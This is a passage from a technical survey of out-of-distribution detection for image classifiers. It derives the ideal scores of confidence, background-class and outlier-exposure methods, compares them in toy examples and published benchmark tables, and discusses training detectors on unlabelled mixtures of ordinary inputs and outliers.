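The earlier layers act as a filter, keeping the features that separate the training classes and discarding the rest. An outlier usually lacks the features that the filter looks for, or has them in unusual combinations, so its feature vector is short or points between the class directions. With evenly spread weight vectors of length one, Pearce and colleagues approximate the confidence as

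1 / ( 1 + (K − 1) exp( −‖z‖ ( 1/(K − 1) + cos θ ) ) )

where ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ its angle to the nearest weight vector. With ten classes, a vector of length 10 that points straight along a class direction gives a confidence of 0.9999. Reducing the length to 4 lowers it to 0.90, and also reducing the cosine from 1 to 0.8 lowers it to 0.81.

They demonstrated the filter by feeding a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels. The images it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognizable features of digits.

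This account makes the optimality condition more plausible. A photograph of a house number looks nothing like an animal that could be either a cat or a dog, but the two may have similar features in the last layer of a network. A score computed from those features depends only on how inputs are distributed in that layer, so the outliers need to resemble ambiguous inputs only in their features.

Pearce and colleagues also answer an objection based on low-dimensional examples, such as the two-Gaussian example of the previous section, where confidence keeps rising with distance from the decision boundary. They reply that such examples leave a network nothing to filter, and that a distant outlier in them is usually made by magnifying an ordinary input, which is impossible for images because pixel values are bounded.

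To measure how often the mechanism fails, they then trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as outliers. Confidence had an average AUC of 0.877, entropy 0.884, and a density model of the last-layer features 0.926. They attribute the 0.042 gap between entropy and density to outliers that land in high-confidence regions and to ambiguous in-distribution inputs. They attribute the 0.074 gap between density and a perfect AUC to overlap, where outliers have the same features as in-distribution inputs. This estimate of overlap is probably too high, since a density score can also misrank outliers that don't overlap if they fall where in-distribution inputs are dense.

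The filter explains both the successes here and the failures in the position paper. A network that separates automobiles from trucks need not keep the features that identify a dog, so if a dog matches the truck features it did keep, the network will be confident that the dog is a truck. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and found that the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. A Mahalanobis detector on those features had an AUC of 0.537, so overlap causes distance-based scores to fail as well as confidence scores.

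Networks with richer features have less overlap. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet, the average AUC rose to 0.990 for confidence and 1.000 for feature density. The datasets were satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which are very easy to tell apart. They warn that their findings apply to unrelated datasets with little ambiguity, and that confidence may do worse on other outliers. The high error rates on ImageNet-OOD support this warning.

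If the usefulness of confidence depends on which features a network keeps, it should also depend on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet classifiers and found that detection by confidence generally improved with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship was weaker and the choice of pre-training data mattered more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 21 detectors on 56 networks that share one architecture but were trained differently. Its results contradict the common assumption that a more accurate classifier is a better detector.

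## Scores that combine confidence with an outlier detector

Ordinary training does not control a classifier's confidence on outliers, but training on proxy outliers makes that confidence part of the objective. One method gives the outliers their own class. Another keeps the K existing classes and trains the classifier to give them equal probabilities on outliers. The resulting scores combine p(i|x), which a binary discriminator estimates, with the highest class posterior m(x), which the classifier's confidence estimates.

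### Adding a background class

A background class is an extra class, K+1, that contains all proxy outliers during training. According to *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), the technique is most common in object detection, where one algorithm proposes image regions and a classifier must then handle the ambiguous ones.

If in-distribution inputs and proxies have shares p(i) and p(o), the class probabilities in the combined data are

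p(y|x) = p(i|x) p(y|x,i) for y = 1, …, K
p(K+1|x) = 1 − p(i|x)

An ideal classifier trained with cross-entropy outputs exactly these probabilities, for the same reason that an ideal discriminator outputs p(i|x). Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that they allow two scores:

s₁(x) = 1 − p(K+1|x) = p(i|x)
s₂(x) = max_{k≤K} p(k|x) = p(i|x) m(x)

The first score is the in-distribution posterior, so it is optimal for outliers distributed like the proxies. The energy score is also optimal for these outliers after training on proxies. The second score is the probability that x is in-distribution and belongs to the classifier's top class. A single network provides both factors of this probability, because dividing its first K outputs by their sum gives p(y|x,i).

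*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* adds a sixth output to a five-class model and flags plant images to which that output gives a high probability. This score is s₁ with its sign reversed. The paper calls it an upper bound "of sorts" on achievable performance when the outliers are known and labelled in advance, which agrees with the optimality of s₁. Adding a class to a trained model disrupted its features, so the sixth output required retraining from a general-purpose network.

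### Training towards equal probabilities

Outlier exposure leaves the classifier's outputs as they are. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) proposed the loss, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed that large auxiliary collections of images or text could serve as the proxies. Writing q(k|x) for the classifier's outputs, the loss is

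average over in-distribution inputs of −log q(y|x)
+ λ · average over proxy outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log q(k|x)

The second term is smallest when every output is 1/K. After training, the detector uses the ordinary confidence score, max_k q(k|x).

To find the ideal output, set λ = p(o)/p(i) and collect everything the loss contains about one input x. Up to a factor that does not depend on q, this is

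−Σ_k t_k(x) log q(k|x), with t_k(x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

The numbers t_k(x) add up to one, so this is the cross-entropy between t and q. It exceeds its value at q = t by Σ_k t_k log(t_k/q_k), which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. An unconstrained model therefore outputs

q(k|x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

This is Theorem 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Its largest value is the implicit score of outlier exposure:

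s₃(x) = p(i|x) ( m(x) − 1/K ) + 1/K

Li and Vasconcelos had already derived an optimal classifier for this loss in *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Their classifier also contains the relative probability that x is in-distribution.

Cross-entropy against equal probabilities is the average of the K ordinary losses, one for each possible label. Outlier exposure therefore has the same expected loss as giving each proxy a random label. If outliers have random labels, s₃ is the probability that the classifier's top class matches the label.

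The formula also shows that the ideal classifier still predicts the same class, because every class receives the same addition. The 2017 paper warned that the extra term might harm classification, but any such harm would come from finite networks and their training.

Wu and colleagues make an objection here similar to the one they made about conflicting gradients in energy training. On a proxy outlier, the slope of the loss with respect to logit k is proportional to q(k|x) − 1/K, so training raises the logit of every class whose probability is below 1/K. They argue that this makes the classifier more likely to mistake the outlier for one of those classes. But the probabilities must add up to one, so the largest cannot fall unless others rise.

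Their second objection is harder to dismiss. In a two-class simulation with movable features, outlier exposure moved outliers into the space between the classes, and some mixed with in-distribution features along the way. Theorem 2 does not rule this out, because it describes only the end of training for an unconstrained model. With a background class, each proxy instead lowers all K ordinary logits.

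### Three different rankings

The toy world shows how the scores differ. Suppose the proxies are uniform over a, b, c and d and have the same share as in-distribution inputs. With two classes, the ideal scores are:

| Input | Confidence m(x) | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.615 | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.545 | 0.491 | 0.718 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| d | 0.99 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.582 |

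Only s₃ ranks d above c, so it is not equivalent to either of the other scores. This reversal lowers its AUC against uniform outliers from 0.64 to 0.59.

The first two scores rank these four inputs in the same order, but not all inputs in general. For example, an input with p(i|x) = 0.9 and m(x) = 0.5 has a higher s₁ than one with p(i|x) = 0.6 and m(x) = 0.95 (0.9 against 0.6) but a lower s₂ (0.45 against 0.57).

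Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that s₃ puts more emphasis on the classifier than s₂ does. For a fixed p(i|x), reducing m(x) from 1 to its minimum of 1/K divides s₂ by K. The same reduction makes s₃ equal to 1/K, regardless of p(i|x).

The two scores are related by

s₃(x) = s₂(x) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

so s₃ is s₂ plus a bonus that grows as the input becomes more likely to be an outlier. If s₂ wrongly ranks an input above another with a higher p(i|x), the bonus only widens the gap. Every pair that s₂ puts in the wrong order is therefore also in the wrong order under s₃. Against outliers distributed like the proxies, the ideal AUC of s₁ is at least that of s₂, which is at least that of s₃.

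The bonus never exceeds 1/K, so with 1,000 classes, s₂ and s₃ can rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' s₂ values are within 0.001 of each other.

The weight λ does not affect the ranking by s₁, but it can change the rankings by s₂ and s₃, which multiply p(i|x) by another quantity. If proxies have a tenth of the total weight in the toy world, s₂ also ranks d above c, with scores of 0.64 and 0.45. If they have a thousandth, p(i|x) is close to 1 everywhere, and both combined scores rank the inputs d, a, b, c, as confidence does. Bitterwolf and colleagues set λ to 1 for the methods they trained themselves. With s₂ or s₃, this training setting is part of the outlier model.

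### Euro coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which s₃ fails completely. The task is to identify which of K countries issued a one-euro coin, given a photograph of one side. One side has a design specific to the country, and the other is the same for all countries. The training set has the same number of coins from each country, and half of each country's photographs show the common side.

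An ideal classifier is certain of the country when it sees a national side, and gives each country probability 1/K when it sees the common side. Now let the proxy outliers be photographs of poker chips, which are easy to tell from coins. The ideal scores are:

| Photograph | p(i\|x) | m(x) | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 1/K | 1 | 1/K | 1/K |
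| Poker chip | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 1/K |

(The paper's appendix misprints the discriminator's output and s₃ for the chips as 1. They should be 0 and 1/K.)

Outlier exposure trains the network to assign probability 1/K to every country for a poker chip, which is already the correct output for the common side of a coin. The score s₃ is then the same for both, so its AUC is 0.75. To accept 95% of the coins, the detector has to accept 90% of the common-side photographs and therefore 90% of the chips.

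More training would not help. If every country has the same set of common-side photographs and each step uses the whole dataset, the combined loss on one of these photographs has the same form as the loss on a chip. The objective therefore does not reward separating the photographs from the chips, although the network was trained on both and could easily separate them.

The separation is perfect with s₁, and also with s₂ in the ideal case, but with s₂ a real detector needs some margin. Suppose there are 20 countries, and the discriminator gives a photograph of a coin's common side a probability of nearly 1 of being in-distribution. The photograph's s₂ is then about 0.05. If the classifier confidently assigns a chip to some country, the chip's s₂ equals the discriminator's output, so that output must be below 0.05. An output of 0.1 would be low enough for s₁, but s₂ would rank the chip above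 the coin.

The score s₃ fails completely only on inputs for which all K classes are equally likely. In the two-class toy world, c is such an input, and its s₃ would be 0.5 for any outlier model. With 1,000 classes, a photograph that could equally well belong to two of them has m(x) − 1/K = 0.499, so p(i|x) still has a large effect on s₃. The problem is most serious when there are few classes or when many in-distribution inputs carry no information about the class.

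### When the bias costs nothing

For outliers distributed like the proxies, s₂ is optimal for AUC exactly when

p(i|x) m(x) > p(i|x′) m(x′) for every pair with p(i|x) > p(i|x′)

leaving aside pairs that never occur. The condition for s₃ is the same with m − 1/K in place of m. Confidence may favour the less likely of two inputs, but not by enough to outweigh the difference in p(i|x).

Both conditions hold if every in-distribution input has an unambiguous label. Then m(x) = 1 wherever p(i|x) is positive, so s₂ equals p(i|x), s₃ equals (1 − 1/K) p(i|x) + 1/K, and all three scores are equivalent. On carefully labelled datasets with few ambiguous inputs, large differences between the methods must come mainly from how well their networks estimate these quantities.

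When labels are ambiguous, s₂ and s₃ lose some accuracy on the assumed outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues defend this loss because the outliers encountered in use will probably differ from the proxies. Changing the proxies changes p(i|x) but not p(y|x,i), so a score that uses both depends less on the choice of proxies. A high s₂ requires both a high p(i|x) and a confident classifier, which provides a second check on outliers that the discriminator accepts because its training data included nothing like them.

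In the extreme case where the proxy is uniform noise, s₁ is close to 1 on every photograph, so s₂ and s₃ are both close to m(x) and rank photographs roughly as an ordinary classifier's confidence does.

Whether that helps depends on where the actual outliers are. Take the ideal scores from the toy world, still trained on uniform proxies with equal shares, and test them on the other two outlier models from the first section. The AUCs are:

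| Actual outliers | s₁ and s₂ | s₃ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, as in training | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mostly c | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mostly d | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

s₃ gains a little when the outliers are mostly ambiguous inputs, but loses much more when they are mostly rare inputs with a clear class, though still far less than confidence alone loses. Using confidence to hedge against the wrong proxies therefore adds a second assumption about the outliers, that the classifier tends to be less sure about them.

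Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ as the "safest option" when little is known about the outliers, but leave open whether it is ever fundamentally inferior to s₃. It cannot be inferior for outliers distributed like the proxies, because s₃ makes every error that s₂ makes. For other outliers s₃ can do better, as the second row of the table shows. Another argument for s₂, which applies even when the outliers are familiar, is that it equals the probability of a correct answer when every answer to an outlier counts as wrong. Answering correctly is a different goal from finding outliers, however, and penalizing the two kinds of error separately leads to an additive rule instead.

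### Changing the proxies or the target

s₁, s₂ and s₃ all contain p(i|x), so they all depend on the outlier model that the proxies represent. The 2017 paper found that proxies close to the in-distribution region could be more effective than distant ones. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) alter some of the proxies during training, changing each in small steps that increase its outlier-exposure loss. The classifier gives the altered images less equal probabilities. The method keeps the uniform target, so Theorem 2 still gives the form of the ideal output for any fixed set of altered proxies, but with a different p(x|o). *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes mixture outlier exposure, which blends in-distribution images with proxies.

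Other methods change the target. The derivation of Theorem 2 works for any fixed target u that adds up to one, and gives

q(k|x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) u(k)

One reason to change u is that some classes have far more training examples than others. *RICASSO* (2024) uses the classes' shares of the training data as the target. Under the formula, plain confidence would then be a poor score. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the data, an input that is certainly an outlier has a confidence of 0.9, higher than that of an in-distribution input with a class posterior of 0.8. A detector would have to measure how far the outputs are from the class shares.

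*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) also describes the uniform target as ineffective for unbalanced data, and uses a background class instead. Theorem 2 does not assume balanced classes, so any such weakness must arise in training finite networks. With either target, members of a rare class still have a low p(i|x) wherever proxies resemble them, because the class contributes little to p(x|i).

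Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target even for balanced data. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a proxy shows a school bus. A uniform target treats the bus as equally related to all three classes, which they call over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure, uses a softened version of the network's own output as the target. It divides the logits by a temperature T, learned during training and kept between 1 and 10, then applies softmax. The target for the bus can then give truck a higher probability than cat or dog. At test time the method discards T and scores inputs in the usual way.

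The target now depends on the network, so Theorem 2 does not apply directly. Wan and colleagues' own analysis holds the target fixed while it updates the logits. Under that assumption, and for a given T, training stops changing the output when

q(k|x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) · q(k|x)^(1/T) / Σⱼ q(j|x)^(1/T)

If x is certainly an outlier, p(i|x) is zero and the output must equal its own softened version. For T above 1 and finite logits, this requires all K outputs to be equal. AOE therefore has the same ideal output on such an input as ordinary outlier exposure. Any preference for "truck" lasts only while training is incomplete, unless the bus could also have come from the in-distribution data.

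For other inputs, the temperature matters. As T grows, the target becomes uniform and the score becomes s₃. As T approaches 1, the target becomes the output itself, the proxies lose their influence, and the score becomes the ordinary class posterior m(x). Solving the equation for the toy world gives these ideal scores:

| Temperature | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (s₃) | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
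| 2 | 0.858 | 0.791 | 0.500 | 0.642 |
| 1.5 | 0.895 | 0.827 | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| 1.1 | 0.940 | 0.883 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| Approaching 1 (confidence) | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.990 |

The learned temperature settled between 1.5 and 2 from every starting value, then fell gradually towards the end of training. In the toy world, scores at those temperatures still rank the inputs as s₃ does, but d is moving up. AOE thus gives confidence more weight than s₃ does, and s₃ already gives it more than s₂. (The version of AOE that trains the network and the temperature jointly also pulls the softened outputs towards equality, so its ideal should be closer to s₃.)

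Wan and colleagues argue theoretically that uniform targets limit separation, which they define as average confidence on in-distribution inputs minus average confidence on outliers. They also derive an approximate upper bound on it. But confidence cannot fall below 1/K, and uniform outputs reach that minimum. For given outputs on in-distribution inputs, uniform outputs on outliers therefore maximize the separation. If AOE helps, it must do so in some other way, perhaps by interfering less with what the network learns about the classes or by generalizing better to new outliers.

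The experiments do show lower error rates. With a ResNet-18 network and joint training, the average FPRs at 95% TPR were:

| In-distribution | Outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar photographs | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar photographs | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 54.8% | 46.1% |
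| ImageNet, 200 classes | Similar photographs | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Nature, textures, varied photographs | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, and most of it came from house numbers, where the rate fell from 52% to 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points across AOE runs. With a WideResNet instead, the gain on the same four sets was only 1.3 points. Wan and colleagues expect less benefit when the proxies are far from every class, because the softened targets are then close to uniform.

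They also tried giving the proxies random labels. If the labels are drawn uniformly, the ideal output is the same as for outlier exposure, by the argument above. On the two CIFAR datasets, the average FPRs were between 0.3 and 3.6 points above or below those of outlier exposure. Differences of that size can evidently occur without the ideal score changing, and all of AOE's gains in the table are smaller than 3.6 points, except the 8.7-point gain on CIFAR-100.

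## Whether labels change the optimal score

Bitterwolf and colleagues sort detection methods by the data they use. Methods that don't use labels, such as density models, likelihood ratios and binary discriminators, all rank inputs by p(i|x) for some outlier model. Bitterwolf and colleagues find that "different solutions arise" for methods that use labels, which could suggest that labels change which detector is best.

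The word "labelled" has three meanings here. In-distribution inputs can have class labels, such as "cat" or "truck". Outliers can be marked as outliers, or mixed with in-distribution inputs in unlabelled data. Outliers can also have class labels of their own, such as the names of diseases that a classifier does not cover. If we know the densities of both in-distribution inputs and outliers, none of these labels changes the best ranking, but they can make a large difference to a detector that learns from limited data.

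### Class labels on in-distribution inputs

The ideal scores from the previous sections do not divide neatly by whether a method uses class labels:

| Method | Class labels in training | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | No | p(i\|x) |
| Ratio of two density models | No | equivalent to p(i\|x) |
| Energy trained on proxies | Yes | equivalent to p(i\|x) |
| Background class, s₁ | Yes | p(i\|x) |
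| Background class, s₂ | Yes | p(i\|x) m(x) |
| Outlier exposure, s₃ | Yes | p(i\|x) (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K |

The scores s₁ and s₂ can come from the same network, trained the same way on the same labels. They differ in whether the formula includes m(x), the highest class posterior.

Class labels cannot improve the ideal detector because a detector receives an input x without its label. The density p(x|i) is the sum of p(x,y|i) over the classes y, so the density ratio does not depend on the label of x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on x detects more outliers at the same false-positive rate, even if it first computes a class posterior from x.

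The same photographs can also be labelled in more than one way. Suppose the two classes of the toy world are cats and dogs, and input c could be either. If someone relabels the data as indoor and outdoor photographs, c may become unambiguous, and s₂ and s₃ will then be higher for c. p(i|x) stays the same because neither the photographs nor the outliers have changed.

Class labels become useful when we are unsure of the outlier model and some of the candidate models depend on the classes. Suppose the outliers have a one-in-four chance of being uniform over a, b, c and d, and are otherwise distributed like the in-distribution inputs that the best classifier gets wrong. A score's expected AUC is its AUC against the weighted average of the two models, which gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.15, 0.19, 0.60 and 0.06. The density ratios are 2.70, 1.57, 0.42 and 0.77, so the best ranking is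 a, b, d, c. This ranking differs from both the density ranking and the confidence ranking, and computing it requires the class posterior.

Class labels can also determine what counts as an outlier. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmarks in which a photograph is in-distribution if it shows one of the known classes, whichever dataset it comes from. For a classifier with a dog class, a photograph of a dog from another dataset is therefore in-distribution. The labels help define p(x|i), but once that density is fixed, they do not change the ideal ranking.

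### What class labels add with finite data

With finite data, class labels can help a network learn better features. The first section compared a separate CIFAR-10 discriminator with one that shared all layers except the last with a classifier. The classification loss and the discrimination loss act on different outputs, so the labels affect the shared discriminator only through the common layers. The average FPRs at 95% TPR, over seven sets of outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, were:

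| Score | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-100, separate | CIFAR-100, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator (s₁) | 23.5% | 19.6% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Classifier confidence | 53.0% | 29.3% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Both combined (s₃) | 21.4% | 16.1% | 41.9% | 33.1% |

For CIFAR-10, the discriminator's gain came entirely from photographs. The rate fell from 66% to 54% on 80 Million Tiny Images and from 84% to 78% on CIFAR-100, while both discriminators already rejected all the synthetic noise. For CIFAR-100, the average gain was less than one point, and the rate on 80 Million Tiny Images rose slightly.

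The shared classifier's confidence also improved greatly on CIFAR-10, although its own loss included no outliers. The improvement did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where the shared classifier's confidence accepted 98% of uniform noise, compared with 23% for an ordinary classifier.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also combined the shared discriminator with an ordinary classifier trained separately. The average rates were 16.0% and 33.4%, almost the same as when both parts came from the shared network. Sharing therefore improves the combined score mostly through the discriminator.

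The discriminator's quality matters. The separate CIFAR-100 discriminator did well alone, but combining it with a classifier raised the rate on house numbers from 14% to 69%. This is probably because of the margin problem from the previous section, where the discriminator's outputs on house numbers were not low enough to outweigh a confident classifier.

A shared network can also train on unlabeled in-distribution images, because the discriminator's loss doesn't depend on class labels. Outlier exposure and a background class can't use these images directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shared training worked better than outlier exposure when only 10% of the in-distribution training images had labels.

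*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) analyses a contrastive objective, which trains a network to give similar features to pairs of images. Without labels, each pair is two altered versions of one image. With labels, a pair can also come from two different images of the same class.

Pairing different images of a class teaches the network to ignore whatever varies within that class, such as the background. This should make outliers easier to detect if they differ from the known classes in the remaining features, but harder if they are unusual only in the features it ignores. A classifier of automobiles and trucks can mistake a dog for a truck for the same reason.

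### Outliers hidden in a wild mixture

Proxy outliers may look nothing like the outliers a system will meet, but a deployed classifier receives real ones mixed with ordinary inputs. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed training detectors on this mixture and labelled in-distribution data.

Let π be the share of in-distribution inputs in the mixture. (Some papers, including this one, use π for the share of outliers instead.) Write p_mix(x) for the density of the mixture. Dividing the first section's mixture formula by p(x|i) gives

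p_mix(x) / p(x|i) = π + (1 − π) · p(x|o) / p(x|i)

For any π below 1, the left side increases with p(x|o)/p(x|i). A discriminator trained to separate in-distribution inputs from the mixture therefore has the same optimal ranking as one trained on labeled outliers, and training it doesn't require the value of π.

The mixture gives a weaker signal than marked outliers do. Suppose that π is 0.9 and that p(x|o)/p(x|i) is 0.2 at one input and 5 at another. Then p_mix(x)/p(x|i) is 0.92 at the first and 1.4 at the second, so a 25-fold difference shrinks to a factor of about 1.5. With marked outliers and equal weights, an ideal discriminator would output 0.83 and 0.17 for the two inputs. With the mixture, it would output 0.52 and 0.42. If we estimated these outputs by counting samples at each input, we would need about 70 times as many samples with the mixture to tell the two inputs apart equally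 reliably.

The formula also assumes that the in-distribution part of the mixture follows the same distribution as the labelled data. Suppose some harmless kind of image is twice as common in deployment as in training, perhaps because of a new camera. With π at 0.9 and no outliers of that kind, p_mix(x)/p(x|i) is 1.8. The detector would rank these images as more likely to be outliers than the input above with a ratio of 1.4, even though that input is five times as common among outliers as among in-distribution data. Marked outliers would prevent this mistake.

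### When the mixture share matters

Ranking inputs does not require π, and neither does setting a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Measuring how many outliers get past that threshold does. The share of the mixture that a detector accepts is

π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% accepts 88% of the mixture. Its FPR is 25% if π is 0.90, but 7.5% if π is 0.92.

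Choosing the threshold that minimizes expected loss also requires π. If the mixture has the same composition as the inputs in deployment, p(i|x) is π divided by p_mix(x)/p(x|i). For an input with p_mix(x)/p(x|i) = 1.4, p(i|x) is 0.64 when π is 0.9 and 0.43 when π is 0.6. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, it is best to accept the input in the first case and flag it in the second.

Even unlimited data may not determine π. Any π no larger than the smallest value of p_mix(x)/p(x|i) is possible, because subtracting π p(x|i) from p_mix(x) then leaves a nonnegative function that can be rescaled into an outlier density.

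Suppose the toy mixture contains 10% outliers, of which 70% are at d and 10% at each other input. Then p_mix(x)/p(x|i) is 0.925 at a, 0.933 at b, 0.94 at c and 2.3 at d. The same mixture could instead contain only 7.5% outliers, with 92% of them at d, 5% at c, 3% at b and none at a. No amount of unlabelled data would distinguish the two explanations.

The smallest value of p_mix(x)/p(x|i) equals π only if some part of the in-distribution region has no outliers, or vanishingly few compared with in-distribution inputs. In the toy mixture, outliers occur everywhere, so the smallest value is 0.925, above the true π of 0.9.

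Narasimhan and colleagues use this idea to estimate π in their Algorithm 1. They assume access to some in-distribution samples of a kind that never occurs among outliers. At each of these samples, p_mix(x)/p(x|i) equals π. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a discriminator between labelled in-distribution data and the mixture, and convert its output into an estimate of p_mix(x)/p(x|i).
2. Average this estimate over the certified samples to estimate π.
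3. Subtract the estimated π from p_mix(x)/p(x|i) and divide by 1 − π, which gives p(x|o)/p(x|i).

They need the value of this ratio as well as its ranking, because their rule for rejecting inputs adds it to the probability of a classification error.

Their experiments use a random 5% of the in-distribution test set as the certified samples, which weakens the guarantee. The average of p_mix(x)/p(x|i) over ordinary in-distribution inputs is the share of the mixture that falls where in-distribution inputs can occur. That share equals π only if outliers never occur there. In the toy mixture the share is 1, so the algorithm would estimate that there are no outliers, and the third step would divide by zero. Using the average to estimate π is more reasonable for a pair such as CIFAR-100 and house numbers, which have little in common.

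### Learning to detect outliers from the mixture

WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, avoids estimating π. It minimizes the share of the mixture that the detector accepts, while rejecting at most 5% of labelled in-distribution inputs and keeping the classification loss to at most twice that of the original classifier. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that this works because the TPR is fixed at 95% if the detector uses its whole 5% allowance, so accepting less of the mixture means accepting fewer outliers. Using the mixture in place of outliers fails if the limit applies to the total share of inputs rejected, because the TPR can then vary.

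The signal is again weak, since with 10% outliers, lowering the FPR from 50% to 10% reduces the accepted share of the mixture only from 90.5% to 86.5%. For two classes, Proposition 3.1 of Katz-Samuels and colleagues bounds how far the learned detector's loss on outliers can exceed the lowest achievable loss. The bound is inversely proportional to the share of outliers. If its other terms are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, then reaching the same bound takes about 100 times as much data with 10% outliers as with pure outliers.

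The proposition extends a theorem that Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2010 for a similar problem without classification. It has little relevance to large neural networks, which can fit random labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that the classification task helps constrain the network, which would be another way class labels could help when data are finite.

WOODS makes the constraints trainable by replacing each yes-or-no decision with a smooth acceptance level between 0 and 1. At a given input, the objective is linear in this level, with slope p_mix(x) − μ p(x|i), where μ is the multiplier on the 5% limit. A model that could set the level freely at each input would therefore accept an input completely if p_mix(x)/p(x|i) is below μ, and reject it completely if the ratio is above μ. This gives the best acceptance region for a TPR of 95%, but it does not rank the inputs within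 either group. Any finer ranking arises because the network cannot reach this ideal.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead try to pick the outliers out of the mixture first. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled in-distribution data.
2. For each image in the mixture, take the class that the classifier predicts and compute the gradient of the loss, meaning the change in the weights that the image would call for.
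3. Subtract the average gradient over the labelled data, and find the direction in which the resulting vectors are largest overall.
4. Keep the images that extend furthest in this direction as candidate outliers. The threshold can be set so that 95% of in-distribution images fall below it.
5. Train a binary classifier between the labelled data and the candidates.

Both papers used CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution, with half of its training images labelled and the other half in the mixture. The mixture contained 10% outliers from the same source as the test outliers. The averages over five sources (house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes) were:

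| Method | Uses the mixture | FPR at 95% TPR | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 79.9% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 59.6% | 76.0% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 18.9% | 71.7% |
| Trained energy | Yes | 19.7% | 73.5% |
| WOODS, energy score | Yes | 11.5% | 74.8% |
| WOODS, extra network layer | Yes | 7.8% | 75.2% |
| SAL | Yes | 1.9% | 73.7% |

Even outlier exposure does well here, although it treats the whole mixture as outliers and nine tenths of the mixture is CIFAR-100. By Theorem 2, with equal weights, its ideal confidence on a clearly labelled CIFAR-100 image is at most about 0.53. This narrows the range of scores but can leave their ranking intact. In this test, training on a mixture that contains the right outliers evidently matters more than having those outliers marked.

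WOODS relied on some labeled outliers, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues used images from the outlier source for validation. When Du and colleagues compare SAL with "WOODS", they use the 7.8% from the variant with an extra layer. Nearly nine tenths of SAL's advantage over that variant comes from one set of scene images, Places365, where the rate was 30% for the variant and 4% for SAL.

In another experiment, Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied the share of outliers. The outliers in both the mixture and the test were varied internet photographs, and the in-distribution was again CIFAR-100. The FPRs were:

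| Outliers in the mixture | Outlier exposure | Trained energy | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 56.1% | 49.9% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |

The ideal ranking for trained energy is the same in every row, so its increase from 43% to 67% must come from estimation. The missing labels may not account for the whole increase, because a mixture with a smaller share of outliers also gives the network fewer outliers in each training step. WOODS has no advantage when the mixture contains only outliers, but its performance drops less as their share falls.

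### What filtering gains and loses

Du and colleagues prove bounds on both errors of SAL's filter. With enough data, the share of in-distribution images that the filter wrongly keeps is at most proportional to R*, the lowest classification loss achievable on the in-distribution data. The filter also catches nearly all outliers if their gradients differ enough from those of in-distribution images.

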